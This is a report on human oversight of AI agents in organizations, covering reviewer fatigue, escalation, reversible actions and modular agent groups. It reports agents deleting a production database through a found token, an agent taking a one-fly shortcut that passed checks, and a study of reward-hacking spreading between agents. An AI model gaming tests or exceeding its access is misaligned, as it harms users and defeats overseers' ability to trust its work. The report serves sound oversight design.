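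Plan approval is only one part of oversight. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, watched agents while they ran, and reviewed the results. Even a careful reviewer can miss important problems in a large unit of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran tests and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Because they were actively checking the work, looking for idle reviewers would not have revealed the failure.

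### When more escalation lets more danger through

If each request makes the reviewer slightly worse at judging the next, an organization can make itself less safe by escalating more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this. A guard, meaning software that scores each proposed action for risk, lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest to one reviewer. Her reliability is the probability that she catches a dangerous action:

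reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never above 1 or below 0.2

In the model, C is the number of actions a reviewer can check before she starts to tire. With C at 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60 percent at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onward. A dangerous action can get through if the guard fails to escalate it or the tired reviewer approves it. Turan ran 125 coding-agent actions through the model at different escalation rates.

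| Capacity C | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the human reviewer works less well than leaving out the least risky ones, because harmless requests use up the reviews she would have done well. When the guard stops sending those requests, the dangerous actions reach her earlier, while she is still reliable.

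This result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve. Turan did not measure any reviewers and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that they tire. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is far too generous, given that fresh testers in Anthropic's trial caught 17 percent. Its formula does not allow reviewers to recover after a break.

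The best escalation rate in the model, 64 to 72 percent, probably reflects the mix of cases. Turan chose hard ones on purpose and labeled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66 percent, as needing approval or an outright block. The best rate would presumably be much lower in a stream of mostly routine requests, so that range would be a poor target. In other settings too, an unnecessary escalation leaves the overseer less attention for the next one, even when she answers it correctly.

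### Alarm floods in industrial plants

Operators of refineries and power stations had the same problem long before AI agents existed. On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, staff then faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

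HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* recounts that during those hours, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled, and the liquid flowed through the pressure relief system into a flare line that could not handle it. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition about 110 meters away and exploded.

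HSE concluded that excessive alarms had made the operators' response less effective, and that their screens gave no overview of the process. It also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep running a unit that should have been shut down. The alarms were one cause among several, and fewer of them would not have corrected the false valve reading.

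The industry now sets limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The best-known guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of Publication 191 from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists EEMUA's targets alongside those of two related standards. In steady operation, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. During a disturbance, the limit is ten alarms in ten minutes. Anything above that is an alarm flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1 percent of its time in alarm floods.

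The guidance attributes ignored alarms to bad design. When too many arrive in normal operation, operators stop believing them and habitually ignore them. In an emergency, they abandon the alarm list and look for the cause some other way. The guidance therefore tells engineers to review every alarm, starting with those that repeat often and needlessly. HSE adds that each alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out.

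The software company already exceeds the target of one alarm every ten minutes. With 60 agents, each overseer receives ten exceptions an hour, or 1.7 every ten minutes. With 120 agents, each receives 3.3, and the IChemE Safety Centre rates anything above two as poor. If all 20 coding agents made the same mistake at once, their overseer would face a flood even though the daily average had hardly changed. The targets come from large plants with central control rooms, and the guidance tells other industries to adjust them. An overseer who needs five minutes per exception can handle a higher rate than an operator who needs ten minutes per alarm.

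When an operator ignores an alarm, the plant carries on toward the fault, but an overseer who ignores an approval request holds up the work, and someone soon complains. A tired overseer is therefore more likely to click "approve" than to leave the request alone, so requests she barely considered are recorded as completed reviews.

### Do agents make their overseers worse?

The trial and the alarm guidance concern people who review badly on a given day. Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer" over time. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they have to step in. An overseer of coding agents, for example, needs an expert programmer's skill to judge each request, but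 the agents take over the work through which she developed that skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train AI models, and a tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. Training may therefore reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. This loop is a hypothesis, but it is plausible wherever approvals feed back into training. The evidence for lost skills comes largely from other kinds of automation, studies of chatbot users and people's own accounts.

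In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh attribute failures of oversight more to what overseers lack. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the agent can and can't do, can observe what it is doing, and have real control over it. Agent products mostly provide the means to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. Passi and Singh call the result nominal oversight. When something goes wrong, the person who clicked "approve" is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

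Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes a shortcut that no approval prompt would have caught. Researchers asked an agent to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the accuracy check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

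Both critiques apply to per-action approval, not to human oversight in general. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits within which agents may act alone, and batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all of it together. Passi and Singh hold that human oversight will always be necessary and want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility. For example, an organization would have to decide who may halt an agent and give that person the time and training to do it.

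Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. The experienced users seem to have shifted their attention from individual requests to how the work was going.

Reviewing larger units of work reduces fatigue, but it does not protect overseers' skills. If they lose the ability to judge code, they will judge plans and batches badly too, and the fruit-fly result would have passed a review of the finished output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI to maintain these skills. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorize while it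 is still running. Nobody has yet tracked overseers of agents for long enough to settle this.

### Signs that review has stopped working

An organization can look for failing review in the records it already keeps, although most of the signs have an innocent explanation as well.

| Sign | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers approve nearly everything | They approve by reflex | Nearly all the requests are harmless |
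| Viewing times are very short, or no longer for complex requests than for simple ones | They don't read the requests | They already know the case from earlier work |
| Refusals and questions become rarer during a shift | They are tired | The riskier work came first |
| Overseers miss errors that someone planted on purpose | They don't catch real errors either | The planted errors were unrealistic or unusually hard to see |

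The approval rate is the weakest of these signs. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of requests, only one point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. The 97 percent approval rate in Claude Code is therefore weak evidence without the trial.

At 250 words a minute, a 500-word request takes two minutes to read, so an overseer who approves it after ten seconds can't have read it all. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that a review was effective, because the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* examined the work actively and still missed the defects. Planted errors test directly whether overseers catch defects, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

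They also warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may later use it to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. An overseer who knows that her manager tracks viewing time can leave a request open while she answers email.

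## Reducing load with slack: time, tolerances and reversible actions

Overseers who approve requests without reading them might read them if there were fewer, and slack is one way to reduce the number. Galbraith's example was a job shop, a factory that makes small custom orders, each with its own route through the machines. Such a shop can reduce the load on its managers by quoting longer delivery times.

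Suppose an order needs six days of work. If the shop promises it in seven, a two-day breakdown makes it late, and a manager has to decide whose work to push back, which affects every department with jobs waiting. If the shop promises it in ten, only a breakdown of more than four days needs a decision. If the shop also keeps stocks of half-finished orders between the machines, the other departments can keep working even then, and the manager might only have to talk to one foreman and one customer. Slack reduces how many exceptions need a decision and how many parts of the organization each one involves.

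### Slack in the work and slack in the overseers

Agents' work can have several kinds of slack. Later deadlines and larger computing budgets work as they do in the job shop. Agents can try out changes in a staging environment, a copy of the live service, where many mistakes show up as failed tests before they reach customers. A longer undo window gives people more time to reverse an action, and a looser approval threshold lets agents do more without asking.

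Overseers have slack when they keep spare hours for surges. Slack doesn't reduce the number of exceptions, but it keeps a surge from creating a long queue. If all 20 coding agents in the software company hit the same problem at once, they create 100 minutes of work. At 83 percent utilization, the three overseers have a combined 30 spare minutes an hour, so they would need more than three hours to catch up, even if they shared the work and dropped all routine checking. At 58 percent utilization, they would need 80 minutes.

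Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running large online services, describes the same trade-off in machines. Some users of Bigtable, a storage system, need immediate answers, while others run long analyses. Google can give the first group clusters with plenty of spare capacity and run the second group's clusters nearly full, at perhaps 10 to 50 percent of the cost. The software company could likewise keep its deployment overseer lightly loaded and assign the other two the reviews that can wait.

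### Which actions can go ahead without approval

Actions that are easy to undo are the best candidates for going ahead without approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests a policy for each. The examples below come from the software company.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a log file | Act |
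| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking computing time that can be cancelled for a fee | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a database | Ask every time |
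| Irreversible | Impossible | Emailing every customer | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Products use coarser categories. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a language model judges the "maybe" cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that agents may edit files inside the project folder without a check, because users can review those edits through version control. The robotics company Nuro built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

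Estimates of how many actions are reversible differ depending on whether they count tool calls or tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls and found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classed 21.5 percent of 536 tools as irreversible and only 5.8 percent as restorable. The two results are compatible because agents use harmless tools far more often. Neither figure shows what share of the software company's exceptions are reversible, since agents presumably escalate the riskier cases.

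### What the software company gains

Suppose 40 percent of the company's 30 hourly exceptions concern reversible actions. The company lets these 12 go ahead and has an overseer review one in four of them later. The overseers then handle 21 cases an hour, made up of 18 live exceptions and 3 delayed reviews. At five minutes each, the load falls from 150 minutes of work an hour to 105, and utilization falls from 83 percent to 58. In the queueing model, the mean wait falls from 7 minutes to about 80 seconds.

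This is not enough for the planned expansion. With 120 agents, the overseers would get 42 cases an hour but have time for only 36. Even if they skipped the delayed reviews, they would be busy every minute. Under the policy, they could oversee about 85 agents at the old utilization of 83 percent.

The 40 percent is also an assumption, and it could be far too high. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted how many approval requests different rules would have triggered. Their guard, which combines the reversibility classes with a check for data leaving the system, would have triggered 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The guard stopped all 29 attacks and the simple rule stopped 18, but the guard did not reduce the number of requests people would have to review. Of 59 actions that added text to a file, only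 15 met the conditions for saving a copy first and going ahead.

### When a reversible action turns out not to be

Suppose 5 percent of the 12 actions an hour are mistakes, and one in ten actions labeled "reversible" is not. The company then makes 0.06 irreversible mistakes an hour, or about one every two working days. If each takes an overseer 100 minutes to repair, utilization rises from 58 to 62 percent. The policy saves overseers time unless the average repair takes more than 12 hours. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers, which may matter much more. But prior approval would not have prevented all of these mistakes either, since the testers in Anthropic's trial refused so few dangerous commands.

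More than one label in ten may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drew a sample of 150 tools that included all 31 that their registry listed as restorable. Sufi then rated the sample and classed only two tools as restorable. This shows how easily the label can change when tools are rated again, but it does not measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested.

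Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, the later edit was lost every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If they were on the same line, the software had to leave the decision to a person, who then had to handle the exception later, when it was harder to judge.

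An undo window may cover only some of the ways to take an action. The hosting company Railway let customers reverse the deletion of a storage volume within 48 hours, but only if they had deleted it from the dashboard. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, recounts how a customer's agent found an access token and deleted a production database through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data and extended the window to deletions made that way. Backups can also fail. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described a Swedish production that had to recut a whole season from raw footage because its backup system had not worked.

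*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends defining undo by whether it reverses an action's consequences. Reverting a file on a developer's machine, for example, does not withdraw a release that customers have already installed.

Agents do not reliably repair their own errors, so the company should build recovery into its systems. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a server carries out an action but the confirmation gets lost. Agents completed 84 percent of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the fault occurred, they recovered in only 47 percent of the cases they could otherwise complete, and agents that tried again often repeated the action, for example by charging a customer twice. The main results come from two small models, though commercial models showed the same gap. In two payment tasks, recovery rose from 40 and 65 percent to 100 percent once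 the server could recognize a repeated request.

An overseer's later review can cause damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents often undo correct work when somebody wrongly accuses them of a mistake. Requiring evidence or a second confirmation before any irreversible step cut this by about 72 percent.

### Setting time limits, stop limits and sampling rates

An undo window protects the company only if someone notices the mistake before the window closes. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The company needs either a longer window or a weekend reviewer.

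Limits on spending or changes should apply to totals as well as to single actions. If each of the 20 coding agents may delete up to 100 records without asking, a shared flaw can lead them to delete 2,000 records before any of them escalates. A set number of failures can also trigger a stop. Claude Code hands control back to a person after the automated check has blocked an agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session.

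The delayed reviews then have to show how often agents make mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of cases are faulty, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Rarer faults take many more audits to find. The software company reviews 24 reversible actions in an eight-hour day, or 48 within a two-day undo window. Those 48 reviews have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one mistake if 5 percent of actions are mistakes, and a 38 percent chance if 1 percent are.

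Finding one mistake does not correct the others, and a random one-in-four sample misses three-quarters of them. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a rule that concentrates reviews on doubtful cases. Each action has a confidence score, which can come from a separate checking model. A reviewer examines every action that scores below a threshold and a random share γ of the rest. The threshold moves whenever she finds an error:

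error below the threshold: threshold falls by η × α

error in a random check: threshold rises by η × (1 − γ − α) / γ

Here α is the share of errors that the organization is willing to miss, and η sets the step size. With α at 20 percent and γ at 10 percent, one error found in a random check raises the threshold by as much as 35 errors below the threshold would lower it. The upward step is so large because only one in ten cases above the threshold is checked, so each error found there represents about ten.

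Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of missed errors approaches α no matter how poor the confidence scores are. Poor scores only increase the number of reviews. But the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and it assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the cases she examines, which real overseers don't do.

Sampling also uses up time that slack was meant to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied this trade-off in simulated audits of financial transactions. Too few audits delayed gathering enough evidence to let the software act alone, but too many became a workload of their own. On one data set, the software handled 84 percent of transactions alone, but people still reviewed 24 percent of all transactions. Deng also proves that past audits cannot establish the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it changes.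 The software company should therefore sample more heavily for a while after switching its agents to a new model.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running, has a well-developed method for deciding when slack has run out. Managers set a target, such as answering 99.9 percent of requests successfully, and treat the remaining 0.1 percent as a budget that teams may use for risky changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives the example of a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and may therefore fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget requires a formal investigation.

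The software company could do the same with its delayed reviews. In four weeks, or 20 working days, it reviews 480 reversible actions. If it tolerates a 5 percent error rate, it has a budget of 24 errors, and after the 25th, agents must ask for approval again. With 60 agents, that returns utilization to 83 percent, which the overseers can manage. But if the company has used the free hours to grow to 85 agents, they would raise 42.5 exceptions an hour, more than the overseers can handle, and managers would be under great pressure to ignore the budget. Google says the method works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop launches.

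These documents explain how Google runs its services but do not compare teams with and without error budgets. Error budgets also suit frequent, small failures better than rare disasters, because one leaked customer database would barely change the error count.

### Do buffers hide defects?

Lean production, the manufacturing approach Toyota developed, discourages buffers because they can hide problems. If a factory keeps a week's stock between two machines, the first can make faulty parts for a week before the second uses one. With no stock, the line stops at once and somebody has to fix the cause. Slack can hide problems with agents too. If deployment agents may run a day late without escalating, nobody has to ask why they keep running late.

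The objection is sound where managers watch only the buffer. Sampling keeps individual defects visible, and a limit on the trend catches gradual decline. For example, the company could allow any single release to be a day late but investigate when the average delay passes four hours. Sampling is slower, though, and may take days to reveal a fault that a line without buffers would reveal immediately. But stopping the line for every fault also takes up overseers' time when three of them have to restart it.

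Research on human organizations suggests that they can have too little slack or too much. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 functional departments of two multinational corporations and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack. They explain that slack lets people experiment but weakens discipline over projects. Nohria and Gulati (1997) warn that too much slack brings "complacency and lax controls", which is close to the lean objection.

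Ramdani et al. (2020) say that many later studies have confirmed the curve. But *Organizational slack*, a study of 529 Taiwanese high-tech companies from 1997 to 2005, found the opposite shape for company performance, which was worst at moderate levels of slack. The studies measured different outcomes, so they don't strictly contradict each other, and neither measured errors or managers' workload. They give the software company no reason to expect that more slack is always better, and no way to calculate the right amount.

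### Slack that nobody chose

In all of these examples, somebody decides what to relax and by how much, but the standard of review can also fall without such a decision. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules so broad that the agent could run almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Each user may have chosen sensibly, but an employer that relied on those prompts would have lost them without deciding to. Anthropic's automated mode now disregards the broadest rules.

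Planned slack has an owner, a limit and a review date, and the organization applies it to actions it picked because it can undo them. Without that planning, slack applies to whatever arrives when overseers are busy, including irreversible actions.

Utilization may even look better when overseers loosen their review without planning to. If they drift from five minutes per exception to three, utilization falls to 50 percent, compared with the 58 percent that the company could reach by choosing which actions to let through.

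## Reducing load by separating agents into self-contained units

Slack stops small deviations from reaching an overseer, but it does not change the connections between groups. In the software company, coding, testing and deployment agents still have different overseers, so settling a disagreement between agents from different groups may take two people.

The company can avoid many of these cases by first putting the agents that depend on each other most under the same overseer, and then restricting the remaining links between groups. Regrouping comes first because restricting links while coding and testing agents were still in separate groups would obstruct the back-and-forth that every change needs, and the agents would escalate more often.

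### Grouping agents by what they produce

Suppose the company sells an accounting program with three parts: invoicing, payroll and reporting. Each part gets a group of 20 agents, including coders, testers and deployers, and one named overseer. Each group has its own tools and tests, and the authority to release its own changes. If a payroll tester and a payroll coder read a requirement differently, the payroll overseer can decide between them at once. Under the old grouping, the testing overseer would have had to explain the case to the coding overseer and agree on an answer, or each might have assumed the other was dealing with it.

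Such a division works if it makes the company nearly decomposable, meaning that the links between the groups are weak but not negligible. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates this with a building that has well-insulated walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but much more slowly between rooms. In the long run the other rooms do affect a room, but only through their average temperatures, not those of individual cubicles.

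Similarly, the payroll overseer can settle most exceptions alone. Invoicing does affect payroll over several weeks, but the overseer needs only a summary of how invoicing is running, such as how often its service fails to respond.

How much regrouping reduces the load depends on how many exceptions come from handoffs between groups, which the company can measure by tagging each exception with the groups involved. Suppose handoffs cause 10 of the 30 exceptions an hour, and regrouping removes three quarters of those. The load then falls by 1/3 × 3/4 = 25 percent, from 150 minutes of work an hour to 112.5, and utilization falls from 83 percent to 62.5. Each overseer still has a separate queue, but the mean wait falls from 25 minutes to about 8. At the old utilization, the three overseers could handle 80 agents, well short of the planned 120.

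This assumes that handoff cases take as long as other cases. They probably take longer, because two people have to confer. If they took twice as long, they would make up half of the load, and the same regrouping would cut the total load by 37.5 percent.

### What the company gives up

The overseers lose some of their specialization. Someone who has only reviewed deployments now has to judge code and tests as well. If that raises the average time per exception from five minutes to six, the remaining 22.5 exceptions an hour take 135 minutes, which cancels 60 percent of the time saved. At 6 minutes and 40 seconds, no time is saved. Overseers should get faster as they learn their product, so the company should judge the change after a few months rather than after the first week.

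Galbraith's main worry about self-contained groups was that a small group cannot keep a narrow specialist busy. This is much less of a problem with agents. A specialist agent consists largely of instructions, tools and reference material, which the company can copy for almost nothing, and the company pays no salary for an idle copy. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) goes further, proposing an organization of agents in which specialists are kept as dormant templates. The system activates one when a task needs it and dissolves the team when the task ends.

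Developers of medical agents have tried grouping them by specialty and by task. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that imitate the medical professions, with one agent per field and a step that combines the agents' opinions. Other systems give each agent a few steps of a standard workflow. Specialist agents make it easier to call in the right expertise and to have agents debate a case. A fixed workflow follows a predictable path, which helps people find errors and enforce rules. Some newer systems combine the two in cross-functional teams, like the software company's product groups. The paper compares the designs by argument and example, so it remains unclear which takes up the least of an overseer's time.

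Duplication can still cause problems, because the three sets of tests and access rights can become inconsistent. If invoicing and payroll store dates in different formats, reporting can no longer combine their data. *Technology strategy, governance structure and interdivisional coordination* (1995) argues that central control has an advantage where divisions have much to gain from agreeing on technical standards. *Cooperative Versus Competitive Structures in Related and Unrelated Diversified Firms* argues that a company with related businesses needs to encourage its units to cooperate, whereas one with unrelated businesses can let them compete. The three parts of an accounting program are closely related, so the company should make a few decisions centrally, such as which data formats and security rules to use.

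### Limiting the links that remain

If every one of the 60 agents can message every other, read its files and change what it relies on, any of the 1,770 pairs can produce an exception. Dividing the agents into units and allowing a single link between each pair of units reduces the number sharply. With k units of s agents each:

links = k × s(s − 1)/2 + k(k − 1)/2

| Units | Agents per unit | Pairs inside units | Links between units | Total |
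|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,770 | 0 | 1,770 |
| 3 | 20 | 570 | 3 | 573 |
| 10 | 6 | 150 | 45 | 195 |
| 12 | 5 | 120 | 66 | 186 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1,770 | 1,770 |

As units get smaller, the total number of links falls and then rises again, because very small units need links to many others. When each agent is its own unit, the total returns to its original value. These counts are upper limits on the number of connections, and they treat all links as equal, although a disagreement between units usually takes more attention than one within a unit. With only three overseers, ten units would leave each overseer responsible for three or four.

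A single link between units helps only if it is narrow. The company can make it narrow with a fixed interface, which lists the few requests one unit may make of another and the form of each answer. For example, payroll may ask invoicing for a client's monthly total but may not read its database. Invoicing's agents can then reorganize the database without telling anyone, as long as the total keeps the same form. Without such a boundary, the two units are close to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called tightly coupled, because a change in one can disrupt the other before anyone has time to step in.

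Separate permissions and data enforce the boundary between agents. An agent without a password for the invoicing database cannot damage it, no matter what the agent misunderstands. Zhu argues for this approach over written instructions, which leave the dangerous option available and rely on the model to ignore it.

Authority can also expire. In Zhu's design, permission covers what an agent can read, use and write, and privilege covers the changes that its decisions can make to the organization, such as approving a release or starting another agent. Software outside the model grants both through a lease, which is tied to one task and has a budget and an end time. An action takes effect only if all of the following hold:

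- It has the required format.
- The lease is still active.
- The lease authorizes the action.
- The action's preconditions hold, such as a passed test.

A payroll deployment agent might get a lease to deploy one change within the next half hour. It loses that authority when it finishes or the time runs out. Agents have no authority between tasks, so a person can stop all of them by revoking the active leases.

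Zhu also wants agents to hand over work as records that contain the output, the evidence for it and its history, instead of as long conversations. The next agent does not have to interpret an earlier session, and the system can replace a failed agent without losing its work. If an output proves faulty, the system marks everything derived from it as unverified and stops the fault from spreading.

Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, which show that the design can work but not that it works better than simpler ones. The design's guarantees also fail if any tool bypasses the software that checks leases, which a single shared password makes possible.

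Permissions that are too narrow also create exceptions. If each of the 60 agents ran into one mistaken refusal in an eight-hour day and escalated it, the overseers would get 7.5 extra exceptions an hour, the same number that regrouping removed. The company should therefore count mistaken refusals separately and widen the permissions that cause most of them.

### What happened when companies divided themselves

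Large companies went through a similar reorganization in the twentieth century. *The Effect of Organizational Structure and Diversification on Firm Performance* (Meeler, 2002) describes how top executives had coordinated functional departments such as manufacturing, sales and finance, and made both daily and long-term decisions. This arrangement stopped working as companies grew and bought other businesses, so many switched to a multidivisional form, in which each division runs its own purchasing, production and sales. Head office keeps responsibility for long-term planning and has a central staff audit the divisions.

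Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, tested whether the new form increased profits in a sample of oil companies from 1955 to 1973. Companies that had adopted it were more profitable while it was spreading through the industry, but the difference disappeared once companies had settled on their structures. The form may have given early adopters an advantage until competitors copied it, or better-run companies may have adopted it first. The comparison cannot fully separate these explanations because the companies chose their own structures.

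Other studies had mixed results. Meeler lists four that found better performance under the divisional form, two that found no improvement, and three with ambiguous results, including Armour and Teece. These studies measured company performance rather than how many problems reached head office, so they are only indirect evidence about overload. Still, their mixed results make it hard to argue that dividing an organization helps regardless of how well the divisions fit the work.

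### Drawing the boundaries in the right place

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether an organization's ties, such as communication and shared employment, match the technical dependencies in its work. Of the 50 studies that described companies and industries, 70 percent found a close match, 22 percent a partial one and 8 percent none. By contrast, 10 of the 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of which were in software, found no match. In some of these projects, developers worked closely together in temporary groups, and in others a few core developers contributed to many parts.

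Agents that share a code base may be more like open-source developers than departments. If so, they could get the work done without firm boundaries between units. The company would still need those boundaries, mainly so that one person can understand and answer for each group's work.

Colfer and Baldwin also examined performance in 64 studies of companies. Structures that matched the work did well in 21 of them and badly in 6, while those that did not match did well in 13 and badly in 10. In all 10 of those failures, the company had divided its work into modules before it understood how the parts depended on one another. Ford, for example, failed when it moved quickly to hand the design of whole car modules to suppliers. Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

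The remaining 20 studies all reported good results from a partial match, in which people knew about more of the technology than their own tasks required. Colfer and Baldwin caution that researchers like to study successful firms, which may explain the uniformly good results. Their figures count studies and do not measure how much a good match improves performance. A later article, *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* (Leo, 2019), still describes support for the hypothesis as inconsistent. A partial match would nevertheless suit the software company, which can keep each agent's access narrow while making sure that the payroll overseer knows how invoicing works.

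*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated what happens when designers put the boundaries between units in the wrong place. Each organization made 30 yes-or-no decisions, which fell into five groups with strong links within each group and weak links between them. The designers did not know about these groups and divided the decisions into anything from 1 to 30 units. In each period, every unit tried reversing one of its decisions and kept the change if its own performance improved, regardless of the effect on other units. A random set of decisions scores about 0.5 on average.

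After 100 periods, organizations with the correct five units scored 0.680 and those with a single unit scored 0.663, averaged over 100 runs. Those with 30 units fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and made little progress after the tenth period, because improvements in one unit kept undoing improvements in others. The single-unit organizations kept improving slowly and reached 0.685 by period 1,000. Small errors in the number of units hardly mattered, since organizations with three or six did about as well as those with five.

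Dividing too finely is therefore the worse mistake, at least in this model. The ranking reversed when organizations could only copy whole units from one another, but very fine division again did worst when they could both copy and adjust. Ethiraj and Levinthal measured the quality of decisions, not the number of exceptions, but the software company could easily fall into the same cycle. Invoicing agents might speed up their service by using more memory on a shared server, which slows payroll down. The payroll agents then do the same, and each unit passes its own tests every time.

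The company would do better to start with three units than with ten or twelve, even though twelve looks best in the table of links. It can split a unit later if the logs show that two of its parts rarely raise exceptions involving each other.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Connected agents can pass on bad habits as well as work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade working around the tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

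In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and saw the code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated every time and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

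That comparison alone does not prove that agents learned the cheat from their neighbors, because Vaid did not assign every cheating neighbor at random. Smaller experiments with planted records provide stronger evidence. When the record of teammates' work contained one accepted cheat instead of none, cheating rose from 44 to 96 percent in one OpenAI model, from 9 to 86 percent in another and from 17 to 58 percent in a third.

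The 2 percent figure suggests that cutting links would contain the problem, but Vaid did not test this directly. In clustered networks, where an agent's neighbors were also neighbors of one another, cheating reached 26 percent of agents, compared with 34 percent in networks with random links. The experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real. Agents had six neighbors in both kinds of network, so neither resembles a set of units with a single narrow link between them.

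The experiments are more informative about what should pass through a link. In one of them, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw those cheats in the shared record, nearly all labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents cheated anyway. Rejecting bad work is not enough if other agents can still read it. This is a problem for designs like Zhu's, in which records carry the work from one agent to the next. The company should let only outputs that pass review cross a boundary and keep failed attempts inside the unit. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and lists removing rejected cheats from the record as a question for future research.

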